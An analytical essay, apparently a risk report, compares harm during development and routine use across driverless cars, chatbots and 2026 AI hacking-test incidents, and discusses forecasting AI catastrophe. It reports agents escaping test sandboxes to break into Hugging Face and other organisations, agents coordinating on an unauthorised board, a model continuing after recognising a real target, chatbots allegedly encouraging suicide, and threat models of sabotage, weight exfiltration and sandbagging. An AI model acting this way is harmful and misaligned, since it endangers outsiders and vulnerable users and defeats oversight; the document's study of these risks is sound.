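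Failure rates can rise for less dramatic reasons too. The National Research Council gives the example of a system that engineers test and fix in the cold, which may then fail more often in the heat even though it has fewer faults. Adding software can also make a system less reliable if it introduces more failures than earlier fixes removed. Parts can wear out, as the Osprey's clutches did, and this moves failures from development into routine use.

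Hours of testing are a poor measure of what engineers have learned. They may learn less from thousands of hours in easy conditions than from a few hours in which they deliberately make sensors fail. Easy early tests can also make a system look more reliable than it is, so its record seems to get worse when realistic testing begins.

In its report, the National Research Council panel accepts these models for planning tests and, if their assumptions hold, for tracking progress. It does not support using them to forecast reliability without thorough validation, which it expects would usually show that they cannot predict beyond the very near future. Forecasting the development share is even harder because it also requires knowing how much people will eventually use the technology.

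## AI so far: harm during testing and harm in use

People have died both in tests of automated driving systems and in their everyday use. The deaths that people blame on AI models such as chatbots happened in ordinary use. The only known harm from testing these models is break-ins at other organisations' computer systems, with no reported injuries.

### The death of Elaine Herzberg

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own experimental driving system, and an operator sat in the driver's seat to take over if necessary. According to Insurance Journal (2019), this was the first death in the United States involving a self-driving vehicle.

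The NTSB reported in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) that the car's sensors detected Herzberg more than five seconds before the collision, but the software never recognised her as a pedestrian. It kept changing its classification of her and so failed to predict her path. Uber had not designed it to expect people to cross outside a crosswalk, or to brake hard when a collision had become unavoidable. Uber had also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking while Uber's system was driving.

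The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone. It also blamed Arizona's lax oversight of testing, as well as Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its operators, which it traced to the company's inadequate safety culture. METRO Magazine's *'Inadequate safety culture' to blame for Uber's automated vehicle crash* (2019) reports that the board also listed Herzberg's impairment and her decision to cross outside a crosswalk as contributing factors. The board asked federal regulators to review automated test vehicles before allowing them on public roads. Prosecutors did not charge Uber, but the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received probation.

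Herzberg's death clearly counts as a death during development. Uber was relying on a person to catch the software's mistakes, much as Boeing relied on pilots to recognise a runaway stabilizer. But Herzberg had no part in the test, whereas most people who died testing aircraft were crew members who had accepted some risk.

### Customers' cars and driverless taxis

Since 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road safety regulator, has required companies to report crashes involving driver-assistance systems and automated driving systems. A driver-assistance system steers and controls speed, but a human driver must watch the road throughout. An automated driving system does all the driving, within certain areas and conditions. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* requires companies to report a fatal crash if either type of system was on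 at any time within 30 seconds of it.

The published death totals come from other people who added up these reports. The Dawn Project (2026), which campaigns against Tesla's software, counted 59 deaths in crashes involving Tesla's driver assistance between 2021 and April 2026. Basenor's *Tesla ADAS Crash Reports Hit Record Highs* cites a journalist's June count of 57. The later count is smaller, perhaps because the Dawn Project and the journalist treated duplicate reports differently. Tesla accounts for about 85 per cent of all driver-assistance crash reports, according to Electrek's *Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hit record 207 in a single month* (2026).

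Driverless taxis have been involved in far fewer deaths. Vehicles run by Waymo, the largest American operator, were involved in three fatal crashes up to August 2026, according to a law firm's guide (Reyes, 2026). *Has a Waymo Car Ever Caused a Fatal Accident?* describes it as unproven that Waymo's vehicles caused those crashes.

Waymo reports 271 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026. If all three vehicles were driverless, the rate is one fatal crash per 90 million miles, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from one per 440 million to one per 31 million. Waymo says it has driven too little to compare its fatal crash rate with that of human drivers, so less severe crashes are a better guide. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the insurance industry research institute IIHS, found that they had 68 per cent fewer police-reportable crashes per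 mile than human drivers in the same places.

Nobody outside Tesla can calculate a similar rate for its cars, because the company does not publish mileage data that others can check. Its monthly crash reports reached a record 207 in May 2026, more than in all of 2021. Electrek notes that drivers are using the system more, so the rate per mile could be rising or falling.

### When customers drive a "beta"

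In 2020 Tesla began giving selected customers a driver-assistance feature called Full Self-Driving Beta. "Beta" is the software term for a version that users still need to test. Tesla later replaced "Beta" with "Supervised", and drivers must still be ready to take over.

If development ends when a maker releases a product to customers, every death in these cars occurred in routine use. But customers who use unfinished driving software on public roads are also testing it. Electrek's *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data* criticises Tesla for using public roads this way while withholding information about what happened in fatal crashes.

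Driverless taxis raise a similar problem. NHTSA describes automated driving systems as "still in development", but Waymo has carried members of the public without a driver since 2020. The table shows how much these choices matter. It uses the lower Tesla total, counts one death for each Waymo crash and assumes that Herzberg's was the only death in testing.

| Rule | Development | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
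| Customers' Teslas and driverless taxis as routine use | 1 | 61 | 1.6% |
| Driverless taxis moved to development | 4 | 61 | 7% |
| Customers' Teslas moved to development | 58 | 61 | 95% |

The figures leave out other manufacturers. Axios' *Car safety tech cuts crashes, insurance claims* (2026) cites NTSB findings that drivers' overreliance on BlueCruise, Ford's hands-free system, contributed to two fatal crashes that happened while it was on. Adding these crashes would barely change the shares.

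The 1.6 per cent seems the most useful figure, because customers were using the cars for ordinary journeys. Even if beta software counts as development, the 95 per cent is too high, because it includes Autopilot, Tesla's older and simpler system. Tesla redacts the software version from its reports, so the public cannot separate Autopilot from the beta software.

*Crash Scenarios Involving Supervised Automation* (Espeland, 2026), a presentation by an NHTSA analyst, comes closest to an official division by phase. It sorts crashes of automated cars by whether a safety driver was aboard. Cars without one accounted for 5 per cent of the crashes in the second half of 2021 and 89 per cent in the first half of 2025. Over the whole period, about 28 per cent of the 1,437 crashes involved a car with a safety driver. Such cars also accounted for about 28 per cent of Waymo's police-reportable crashes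 in the IIHS study (25 of 89).

That 28 per cent is a rough estimate of the share of crashes that happened during development, because cars with a safety driver are usually being tested. The share is falling as driverless mileage grows, so the decline is not evidence that driverless cars are becoming more dangerous.

It is hard to tell from the federal data even whether a car had a driver. Jang found in *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) that Waymo enters "None" for the driver of a driverless car, while Cruise, a former competitor, entered a remote operator. Searching the 2021–2024 data only for "None" returns 456 crashes, all but one of them Waymo's. Including remote operators raises the total to 576.

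### Involvement and cause

All of these counts record involvement. NHTSA's definition of a crash includes cases where a vehicle touched nothing but someone alleges that it contributed to another vehicle's collision. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) calls the reports an early-warning mechanism for finding defects.

Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* reproduces Waymo's account of a motorcyclist's death. He ran into the back corner of a Waymo that was slowing to turn right. He fell into the road, and a passing car hit him and drove away. In January 2025 a Waymo was among several vehicles in a crash that killed one person in San Francisco, and Reyes Law cites a news report saying that nobody blamed the Waymo. Both deaths count as involving an automated vehicle.

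Such cases may be typical of driverless taxis. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviewed 78 crashes that caused an injury or set off an airbag and found that many involved serious mistakes by other drivers. Jang found that automated cars hit the other vehicle in only about one in nine of the more serious rear-end crashes.

But the operators write the descriptions in these reports. In 26 crashes, the damage showed that the automated car had hit the other vehicle. A language model reading only the descriptions identified 7 of them. Anyone who relies on the descriptions alone is therefore likely to underestimate how often the automated car hit the other vehicle.

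The cause of a crash involving driver assistance is often unknown. By October 2026, Electrek had matched nine of Tesla's redacted reports to fatal crashes that local news had covered without mentioning the system. In two of these crashes, in Florida and Arizona, a Tesla was stopped in a motorway lane when another vehicle hit it from behind. Either the system or the driver may have stopped the car.

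The count also depends on how soon before a crash the system must have been on. Tesla's safety statistics include a crash only if the system was on in the previous five seconds, according to a June letter from Senator Markey's office (2026). NHTSA's limit is 30 seconds. The shorter limit misses crashes in which a driver took over from a dangerous manoeuvre six seconds earlier and could not recover, while the longer one includes some in which the system did nothing wrong.

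### Deaths alleged in lawsuits over chatbots

The deaths that people attribute to chatbots have become public mainly through lawsuits. The accounts that follow are allegations, and the companies dispute responsibility.

In October 2024 a mother in Florida sued Character.AI, whose users talk with invented characters, over the suicide of her 14-year-old son. She alleged that its chatbots had drawn him into an intense emotional relationship and failed to respond properly when he mentioned suicide. Parents in Colorado sued the company in 2025 over the death of their 13-year-old daughter. Character.AI expressed sympathy, said it took safety seriously, and later stopped open-ended chats for users under 18. In January 2026 it agreed to settle these and other families' cases, which leaves undecided whether its chatbots caused the deaths.

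The parents of a 16-year-old in California sued OpenAI in August 2025, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged their son's suicide and isolated him from his family. OpenAI denied in court that it had caused his death, saying that he had broken its terms of use and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. Seven more lawsuits followed that November, four of them over suicides. OpenAI called the cases heartbreaking and said that it trains ChatGPT to recognise distress and guide people towards real-world support.

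In December 2025 the estate of an 83-year-old Connecticut woman sued OpenAI and Microsoft, alleging that ChatGPT had reinforced the delusions of her son, who killed her and himself. OpenAI said it would review the claims and was continuing to improve ChatGPT's responses to people in distress.

These lawsuits concern nine deaths. Eight American state attorneys general later sued OpenAI, on 14 October 2026, alleging among other things that ChatGPT had assisted suicide and violence or failed to discourage them, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Tech Policy Press, 2026). OpenAI replied that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states.

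All nine deaths occurred in routine use, and no one is known to have died in testing. The development share for AI models is therefore zero if chatbots caused at least one of the nine deaths, and undefined if they caused none.

The number of lawsuits is a poor measure of how many people chatbots have killed. About 9 people in 100,000 die by suicide each year worldwide. At that rate, about 90,000 of a billion chatbot users would die by suicide each year even if chatbots had no effect. A 1 per cent increase would mean 900 more deaths, which would be as hard to detect in national statistics as Chernobyl's additional cancers. If chatbots instead prevented 900 suicides by persuading people to seek help, the decrease would be equally hard to detect and would not lead to lawsuits.

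### Break-ins during tests in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of AI agents, which are AI models that carry out tasks in many steps using software tools. It had switched off some of its usual safeguards for the test (OpenAI, 2026). The agents escaped their isolated test environment and broke into the working systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, apparently to get solutions to the test.

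The disclosure prompted Anthropic to review its own hacking tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported on 30 July that Claude models had broken into three organisations' systems.

| | OpenAI's tests | Anthropic's tests |
|---|---|---|
| When | July 2026 | April to July 2026 |
| Who was affected | Hugging Face, plus accounts on four other services | Three organisations, plus other computers that ran a malicious program |
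| Scale | About 700 agents over six days | 6 of 141,006 test runs |
| Known damage | Access to private data, including test solutions | Stolen passwords and keys, access to several hundred database records, malicious program run on 15 systems |
| Who noticed | Hugging Face and OpenAI | Anthropic, in a later review |
| Reported deaths or injuries | None | None |

Earlier accounts of the Hugging Face incident suggested that one or two agents were involved. Independent investigators found that the number was about 700, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). They also found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe spending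 six days at OpenAI examining the incident.

The damage could have been worse. According to Fortune (2026), Hugging Face counted 17,600 agent actions, most of which failed. An employee who helped write the company's account of the incident said the agents made every potentially destructive request to its cloud service in a mode that only simulates the result.

OpenAI tightened its controls, which slowed its research, and shut down the prototype model involved. California sued the company on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (Los Angeles Times, 2026).

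Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests on 23 July, the day its review began. On 27 July it notified the affected organisations, except one that it had still not reached when it published its report. The other two had noticed nothing, as Chan (2026) also reports in *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage*.

Anthropic attributes the incidents mostly to a mistake in the test setup. It had told the models they had no internet access, but they did because of a misunderstanding with a testing partner, so they mistook real systems for parts of the exercise. This explains much of what happened but fits one of the three incidents poorly. In four runs, the model Opus 4.7 recognised in its written reasoning that its target was real and continued anyway. A newer research model stopped when it reached the same conclusion.

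Anthropic's figures also give a rare measure of exposure in AI testing. Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, but the comparable rate for released models is unknown. Anthropic says the safeguards on its public models would have blocked this behaviour, so the tests were riskier than ordinary use partly by design. The tests put outsiders at risk, as in Tempe.

### Internal use and changing models

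Employees of AI developers can use a new model for programming and research before its release. This is similar to an aircraft maker running an airline with an unapproved type of aircraft, which does not normally happen. The employees are using the model to get work done, so this use is not a test. If routine use begins at approval, it is not routine use either, because the developer has not yet declared the model ready for the public.

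It is therefore best to treat internal use as a third phase, which can continue after release. In January 2025, METR, which evaluates AI models, warned in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* that someone could steal an unreleased model, employees could misuse it, or the model could pursue goals that its developer did not intend. METR argued that testing just before release suits products such as cars and toys, whose main risks fall on the consumer. It recommended testing a powerful AI model before its developer's staff use it widely.

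The approval date and the purpose of the activity give different answers for several of the cases above.

| Activity | By release date | By purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Uber's drive in Tempe | Development | Test |
| A customer's journey with a beta feature | Routine use | Ordinary use, partly a test |
| A released model's part in the Hugging Face break-in | Routine use | Test |
| A research prototype's part in the same break-in | Development | Test |
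| An employee's programming with an unreleased model | Development | Ordinary use |

The Hugging Face incident appears in two rows because it involved both GPT-5.6 Sol, which was apparently already on the market, and a more capable prototype. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the prototype was mainly responsible, and OpenAI had never intended to release it. Like the XB-70, the prototype will never enter routine use, so any harm it causes counts as harm during development.

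Release dates are also less informative for AI because developers keep changing released models. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. In April 2025 it withdrew an update within days because the update had made the model excessively flattering. By then many people had used a version that was only days old, although GPT-4o had been on the market for almost a year.

Waymo decides whether each new version of its cars' software is ready, but its published crash rates combine all the versions, because dividing the miles among them would leave too few for reliable comparisons. Someone could reasonably treat the first weeks of each version as development, but no published data would let them count harm that way.

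### The European Union's research exemption

Where testing ends has also become a legal question. The European Union's AI Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market, except for testing in real-world conditions.

By October 2026 the European Commission had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models. Some lawyers argue that the exemption means the law does not cover such tests, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026). On 4 December Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies, possibly that month.

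The companies can reasonably argue that they were not doing real-world testing, which the Act defines as trying a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation. Both designed their tests as simulations and did not mean to try their systems outside one.

The Act exempts work done before a model is put on the market, so a model already on the market no longer qualifies. The Act also requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks from the models' development as well as their use. The exemption therefore seems to apply more clearly to research prototypes than to released models. This would be awkward for regulators, because a prototype was the main cause of the largest of these incidents.

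### What incident databases record

Public databases of AI incidents provide only limited evidence of the share of harm that occurs during development. The AI Incident Database, which relies largely on news reports, has a coding scheme from Georgetown University that records whether a system was deployed or being tested, who was running the test, and whether the conditions were controlled. Analysts have applied the scheme to only some of the incidents. A separate scheme from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology classifies incidents as occurring before or after deployment. Neither scheme has a category for internal use, and "after deployment" does not distinguish a customer's use of a released model from a laboratory's test of it.

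The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that defines an incident as harm from the development, use or malfunction of an AI system, so it groups harm during development with harm in use. But its entry on Claude, *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), makes clear that the break-ins happened during tests. A researcher could work out the phase of each incident by reading its entry, but should check the summaries against the original reports because the monitor uses AI to write summaries like this one.

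A complete set of codes would still give a biased share, because harm in testing and harm in use become public in different ways. Users, families, lawyers and journalists can report what a released chatbot did. If an unreleased model causes harm, the public usually learns of it only if the victim notices or the laboratory looks for it and publishes what it finds. Anthropic's earliest incidents dated from April, and it found them in July only because OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to look. A laboratory that has reported no such incidents may not have checked.

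When laboratories do check, they can be more thorough than the public because they can search the complete record of every test. Outsiders cannot search ChatGPT's conversations in the same way to find out how often they contribute to harm.

Mandatory reporting would make it easier to compare harm during testing with harm in use. American companies must report a fatal crash involving an automated car within five days of learning about it, whether or not the car was being tested. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced AI models, is the closest equivalent. Large developers must send California summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, and must report critical safety incidents within 15 days. But most of the incidents the law covers involve death, injury or catastrophic risk, so developers may not have to report a break-in that hurts nobody.

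## Whether these records can forecast when AI will fail

A forecaster could use the records of aircraft, rockets and reactors to estimate what share of AI harm will occur in development, whether the first AI catastrophe will come before or after a model's release, or how dangerous a particular test is. Each estimate requires different evidence, and a forecaster can easily base one on evidence about another.

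The share of harm that occurs after release depends mostly on how much people then use the technology, as the airliner record shows. If chatbots give dangerous advice in a small fraction of conversations, nearly all the victims will be members of the public, because testers have so few of the conversations.

The timing of the first catastrophe depends more on the risk at the start. Rockets are the best guide to this. Based on Cross and Vesely's estimates for a 100-flight programme, the first ten flights account for about 26 per cent of all failures but 43 per cent of first failures.

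The danger of a single test depends on how people run it. BORAX-I and SL-1 had similar power surges, but only SL-1 had anyone nearby. That comparison is more useful for planning an AI test than any technology's share of deaths during development, because it draws attention to what the model could reach if the test went wrong.

### The odds for the first catastrophe

Let H_d be the expected number of catastrophes over the whole of development, and H_u the expected number over the whole of routine use. Statisticians call these cumulative hazards. If catastrophes strike independently of one another, the chance of getting through development without one is e^(−H_d), and the chance of getting through both phases is e^(−(H_d + H_u)). If a catastrophe does occur at some point, the chance that the first one falls in development is

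(1 − e^(−H_d)) / (1 − e^(−(H_d + H_u)))

Nobody knows the real hazards for AI, so the values below are invented.

| H_d | H_u | Chance of any catastrophe | Chance that the first is in development, if one occurs | Development's expected share of all catastrophes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 10% | 51% | 50% |
| 0.05 | 0.5 | 42% | 12% | 9% |
| 0.05 | 5 | 99% | 5% | 1% |
| 0.05 | 50 | Nearly 100% | 5% | 0.1% |

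More use pushes development's share towards zero, but the chance that the first catastrophe comes in development never falls below about 5 per cent, because development happens before use. In the bottom row, using the share as a forecast would understate this chance by a factor of about 50.

This floor disappears if the two phases overlap. Developers test each model before releasing it, but they test new models while the public uses older ones, so for AI as a whole both hazards are present at once. If both hazards are steady, the chance that development causes the first catastrophe is H_d / (H_d + H_u), the same as the share in the last column. The longer formula therefore suits questions about a single model, or about an ability that no released model has yet.

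The answer also depends on whether a forecaster counts the developer's internal use as testing. Suppose the cumulative hazard is 0.05 in testing, 0.1 in the developer's own use before release and 0.5 after release. If a catastrophe occurs, there is a 10 per cent chance that the first one comes in testing and a 19 per cent chance that it comes in internal use. Counting internal use as testing therefore raises the forecast for testing from 10 to 29 per cent.

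### Harm that needs only one system

Only some of these hazards grow with the number of users. A chatbot that gives dangerous advice once in a million conversations does more harm as more people talk to it. But someone can steal a model's weights once a single copy exists, even if the model has no users. Weights are the numbers produced by training, and anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model.

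For harm of this kind, months are a better measure of exposure than conversations. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) notes that Anthropic's staff had an early version of the model Mythos Preview for six weeks before the company announced it. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about six months. If a model then stays in service for a year and the risk is the same every month, six weeks of use before release account for 10 per cent of the total risk, and six months account for 33 per cent. If exposure were measured in conversations, either period would account for almost none of the risk.

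A model is not especially at risk of theft during development. Delaney and colleagues think that stealing an unreleased model is probably no easier than stealing the weights of a public one, and may be harder. The risk can also continue after both development and public use have ended. METR points out that withdrawing a model from the public ends misuse by customers, but a thief can still take the weights for as long as the developer keeps them.

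Airliners are a poor comparison for any danger AI poses when it is not in use, because a parked aircraft endangers hardly anyone. Plutonium is closer, because it is dangerous in the wrong hands even before anyone builds a bomb with it.

### The case that danger begins before release

METR argues that AI models should be tested before their developers use them widely, because a powerful model, unlike a toy, could endanger people who have never bought or used it. Its examples include a company's internal AI agent sabotaging research, copying its own weights to outside computers or recruiting human supporters. Some of this could happen even during training. METR compares AI with research on dangerous pathogens and nuclear technology, where society demands strong security long before anyone uses the results.

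Delaney and colleagues give further reasons to expect a company's internal model to be more dangerous than the one it has released. The internal model is usually more capable and may have access to training systems and security controls. Staff sometimes use versions without the safety filters that the public gets, and few outsiders can examine the model. The period before release has generally become shorter since GPT-4, but Delaney and colleagues expect that companies may hold back models that greatly speed up AI research, to avoid helping competitors, and this would raise H_d.

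They also describe a failure that would be hard to place in either phase, because it would begin in development but harm people in routine use. An AI model that helps produce training data for its successor could corrupt the data, and the successor could then cause harm after release.

Lawmakers have accepted part of this argument. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both require developers to explain how they manage catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight.

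The best reply to METR is that its argument shows harm before release is possible but not that it is likely. The argument establishes that H_d is above zero, but provides little evidence about whether it is larger than H_u. The break-ins of 2026 confirmed that a test can harm outsiders, but they injured nobody, and the largest involved a released model. METR also accepts that testing before release can prevent many harms, such as the spread of knowledge about weapons of mass destruction. If those harms are the most likely, the usual emphasis on release is about right.

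### The case that danger comes with adoption

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor take nearly the opposite view in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect both the benefits and the risks of AI to come mainly from deployment. A better model changes little until people build products on it and reorganise their work around them, which took decades with earlier technologies. Factories gained little from electricity until their owners redesigned the buildings and production lines around it, nearly 40 years after the first central power station.

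The need for safety slows adoption further. A program can learn chess in hours by playing millions of games against itself, but driverless cars took more than two decades to develop because their makers could not let them learn through repeated crashes in traffic. Narayanan and Kapoor also cite a tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous response to infection, which seemed very accurate in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals.

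The sepsis tool supports them because its worst failures appeared only in use, and such failures make hospitals cautious about the next tool. If the same is true across the economy, H_u will be much larger than H_d but will build up slowly enough for people to respond.

*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from the AI Futures Project, a group that expects very rapid progress, objects that the boldest adopters will set the pace. Hospitals may be slow to adopt AI as institutions, but the reply cites a study in which 76 per cent of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without waiting for their employers. It argues that the boldest adopters of all are AI companies, which face little regulation, know how to use the technology and have strong reasons to use their newest models for AI research. If that research produces far more capable models, slow adoption elsewhere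 offers little protection.

Narayanan and Kapoor had anticipated part of this. They wrote that AI development already relied heavily on AI, and they expected automation to increase gradually, without a sudden turning point. The AI Futures Project replies that it also forecasts a gradual increase, though a very steep one.

The positions have since moved closer. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) say they take the prospect of AI automating AI research seriously and will measure it. They plan to use newer models to repeat their first tests, in which expert reviewers rejected the papers that AI agents wrote. They still expect human and organisational change to set the pace of AI's effects, and want society's ability to withstand failures to become a central defence.

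Part of the remaining dispute is about what counts as deployment. A company that lets AI agents rewrite its training software has adopted AI for very consequential work. METR would say that this happens before deployment, but someone who accepts Narayanan and Kapoor's whole argument about adoption could still call it deployment. The two sides disagree more substantially about whether a model used only for its developer's own work could cause a catastrophe before anyone else adopts it. The older records provide almost no evidence on that question, because no prototype airliner did any of the work of designing its successor.

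### Why the choice of past cases changes the answer

A 60-year-old smoker who runs marathons belongs to the classes of smokers, marathon runners and 60-year-olds. Each class has its own death rate, and statistics alone do not determine which rate applies to him. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. The problem also arises with rockets, since the estimated risk of a first flight depends on what counts as a new rocket.

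Many philosophers treat the problem as an objection to frequentism, which defines probability as how often something happens in a class of cases. Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that the problem is much more general. Someone who defines probability as a degree of belief faces the same difficulty in deciding which evidence should shape that belief. Theories can avoid the problem by placing almost no constraints on belief, but then they don't explain why probabilities should guide action.

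Hájek's solution is to treat conditional probability as basic. On this view, a smoker who also runs has one probability of dying given that he smokes and another given that he runs, and there is no further, unconditional probability to find. A forecast of AI failure should therefore always state its reference class, as in "5 per cent, if AI models fail like new rockets". This makes its assumption explicit, but anyone acting on the forecast still has to decide which class to rely on.

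Having many recorded cases is only a limited help in forecasting the first AI catastrophe, because that is a single event. Roth and Tolbert, in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale in Machine Learning*, distinguish estimating one individual's probability from making many such predictions together. Statistical methods can help with the second, since forecasters can compare a large set of predictions with the outcomes.

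Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that there is "no useful reference class" for AI risk and no precise model of it, so probability estimates are personal judgements that vary wildly. They call catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals that its developers did not intend, a speculative risk because its true probability may be zero and research could show this. They compare it to the risk from an asteroid that astronomers in early 2025 gave a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth, until better measurements resolved the question.

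The AI Futures Project responds that nuclear war, which Narayanan and Kapoor do not consider speculative, has the same problem. On the forecasting website Metaculus, a quarter of estimates of the chance of a nuclear war before 2050 were 16 per cent or lower, and a quarter were 40 per cent or higher. The group also cites the economist Tyler Cowen, who in early March 2020 described two camps on COVID-19. "Base-raters" noted that most alarming scenarios do not come true, while "growthers" extrapolated the rising case numbers and were right.

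One memorable success does not show that growthers are usually right, and the group itself mentions the 1910 panic over Halley's Comet. Its stronger, more general point is that being unable to calculate a risk is no reason to act as if the risk were zero.

Narayanan and Kapoor also use a reference class when they predict AI adoption from the history of electricity and computers. *AI is not normal technology*, a critical essay, objects that gradual effects so far do not show that AI belongs with those technologies. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly reply that history includes many cases of slow adoption and very few catastrophes, so it is a better guide to adoption than to catastrophes. But their claim that risks arise mainly from deployment is partly a forecast about catastrophes, so it needs evidence other than adoption speeds.

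### How a rocket regulator chooses comparable cases

Rocket companies have to choose a reference class when they launch a new vehicle. The FAA's *Probability of Failure Analysis*, draft guidance from August 2025, describes an accepted way to choose one. If a vehicle has flown fewer than two times, its operator must estimate the chance of failure from earlier vehicles developed and launched "in similar circumstances".

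The operator first proposes criteria for similarity. It then divides each past flight into phases, such as an engine burn or stage separation, and scores each phase as a success, a failure or something in between. Next it tests whether the proposed criteria matter. Finally it chooses a set of flights, and may give less weight to flights of vehicles less like its own.

The FAA groups the criteria under three headings. The first, vehicle characteristics, includes the propellants, the control system and how well earlier flights have proved the technology. The second, the developer's approach to reliability, matters because developers who "fail fast, fail forward" have had more failures on early flights than those who tried to remove weaknesses before launch. The third, organisational processes, includes the developer's experience, audits, staff turnover and safety culture.

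Without a statistical test, an operator could keep dividing past flights until some group gave a convenient answer. The FAA illustrates the test with the first two flights of new rockets by new operators. It splits them into three groups, according to whether the operator had ever built a rocket and whether the engine was brand new. If *r* flights in a group failed and *s* succeeded, the plausible failure rates follow a beta distribution with parameters *r* + 0.5 and *s* + 0.5, which gives the intervals in the last column.

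| Group | Failures / flights | Failure rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All new operators | 19 / 67 | 28% | 19% to 40% |
| "High" | 10 / 14 | 71% | 45% to 89% |
| "Medium" | 4 / 27 | 15% | 5% to 31% |
| "Low" | 5 / 26 | 19% | 8% to 37% |

The "high" group clearly differs from the others. The "medium" and "low" groups overlap so much that the FAA sees no basis for separating them, and rockets in the "medium" group failed slightly less often than those in the "low" group. Together, the two groups had 9 failures in 53 flights, or 17 per cent. An operator whose rocket belongs in the "high" group would therefore badly underestimate its risk of failure by using the 28 per cent average.

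### Trying the procedure on AI

A new AI model is more similar in design to earlier AI models than to any machine in these records. Its parts cannot wear out like the Osprey's clutches, but every copy has the same faults, just as every 737 MAX had the same software. Companies that release a model and correct it afterwards approach reliability more like Starship's developer than like an airliner manufacturer. The organisations that develop AI are mostly young and do much of their own safety testing.

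Those similarities support different forecasts. Starship failed repeatedly early in its development, while the MAX passed its tests and failed in service. The FAA sensibly handles this by choosing a different reference class for each phase of flight. The record of capsules can help estimate a winged spacecraft's risk during the most punishing part of re-entry, but not during the glide to the runway. Forecasters could likewise choose a different record for each kind of failure: earlier vehicles for driverless cars, earlier test runs for break-ins, and thefts of other trade secrets for stolen weights.

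The statistical test does not work for AI catastrophes because there have been none. With no failures in any group, it is very hard to show that one group is safer than another.

The choice of what to count as a trial is also unclear. Suppose developers have released 50 powerful models without a catastrophe. The upper limit on the risk, at 95 per cent confidence, is then about 6 per cent per model. Someone could instead count a billion conversations without a catastrophe, which gives an upper limit of about 3 in a billion per conversation. Doubling the number of users would double the total risk forecast from conversations but would not change the forecast from models. A launch is a natural unit for rockets, but choosing a unit for AI first requires a theory of what would cause the catastrophe.

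AI models also change quickly. The FAA advises operators to discount or drop a vehicle's past flights after a significant upgrade, such as the step from Falcon 1 to Falcon 9. A new model with much greater abilities seems like a comparable upgrade. If so, a long safe record with weaker models is weak evidence of the new model's safety, and forecasters have to start again with almost no data every few months.

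The procedure should work better for smaller and more frequent failures. The FAA suggests that operators reconsider their method if the two most recent failures are fewer than 1 / (1.5 × P) flights apart, where P is the failure probability they had predicted. For a predicted 5 per cent, that is about 13 flights. A laboratory that expected one break-in per 23,500 test runs, the rate Anthropic found, would have to reconsider if a second break-in came within about 15,700 runs of the first. But the six runs in which Anthropic found break-ins came from only three incidents, so a single mistake in setting up a test could meet the FAA's criterion several times.

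Outsiders could apply such a rule only if laboratories reported their failures. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in to European regulators. But the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* warns that the legal duty to report has important limits, and that similar incidents could go unreported if regulators interpret the duty narrowly.

### Where testing an AI model differs from testing a machine

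Test pilots usually fly over deserts or the sea so that a crash won't hurt anyone below. An AI agent that gets out of its test environment can reach any computer on the internet, as outsiders discovered in 2026. Failures in AI testing could therefore do more harm than the records of test flying suggest, much as carrying passengers raised the death toll in the Osprey crash at Marana. The harm could also continue after the test ends, because nobody can take back a model once it has been copied.

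Unlike an airliner, an AI model may behave differently if it detects that it is being tested. Delaney and colleagues describe models that might deliberately underperform to hide an ability, or behave well in evaluations while pursuing other goals in use. Tests can also mislead without any deception by the model. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a study of how companies govern internal use of AI, notes that a model can learn to behave properly in training and then fail to do so in real use.

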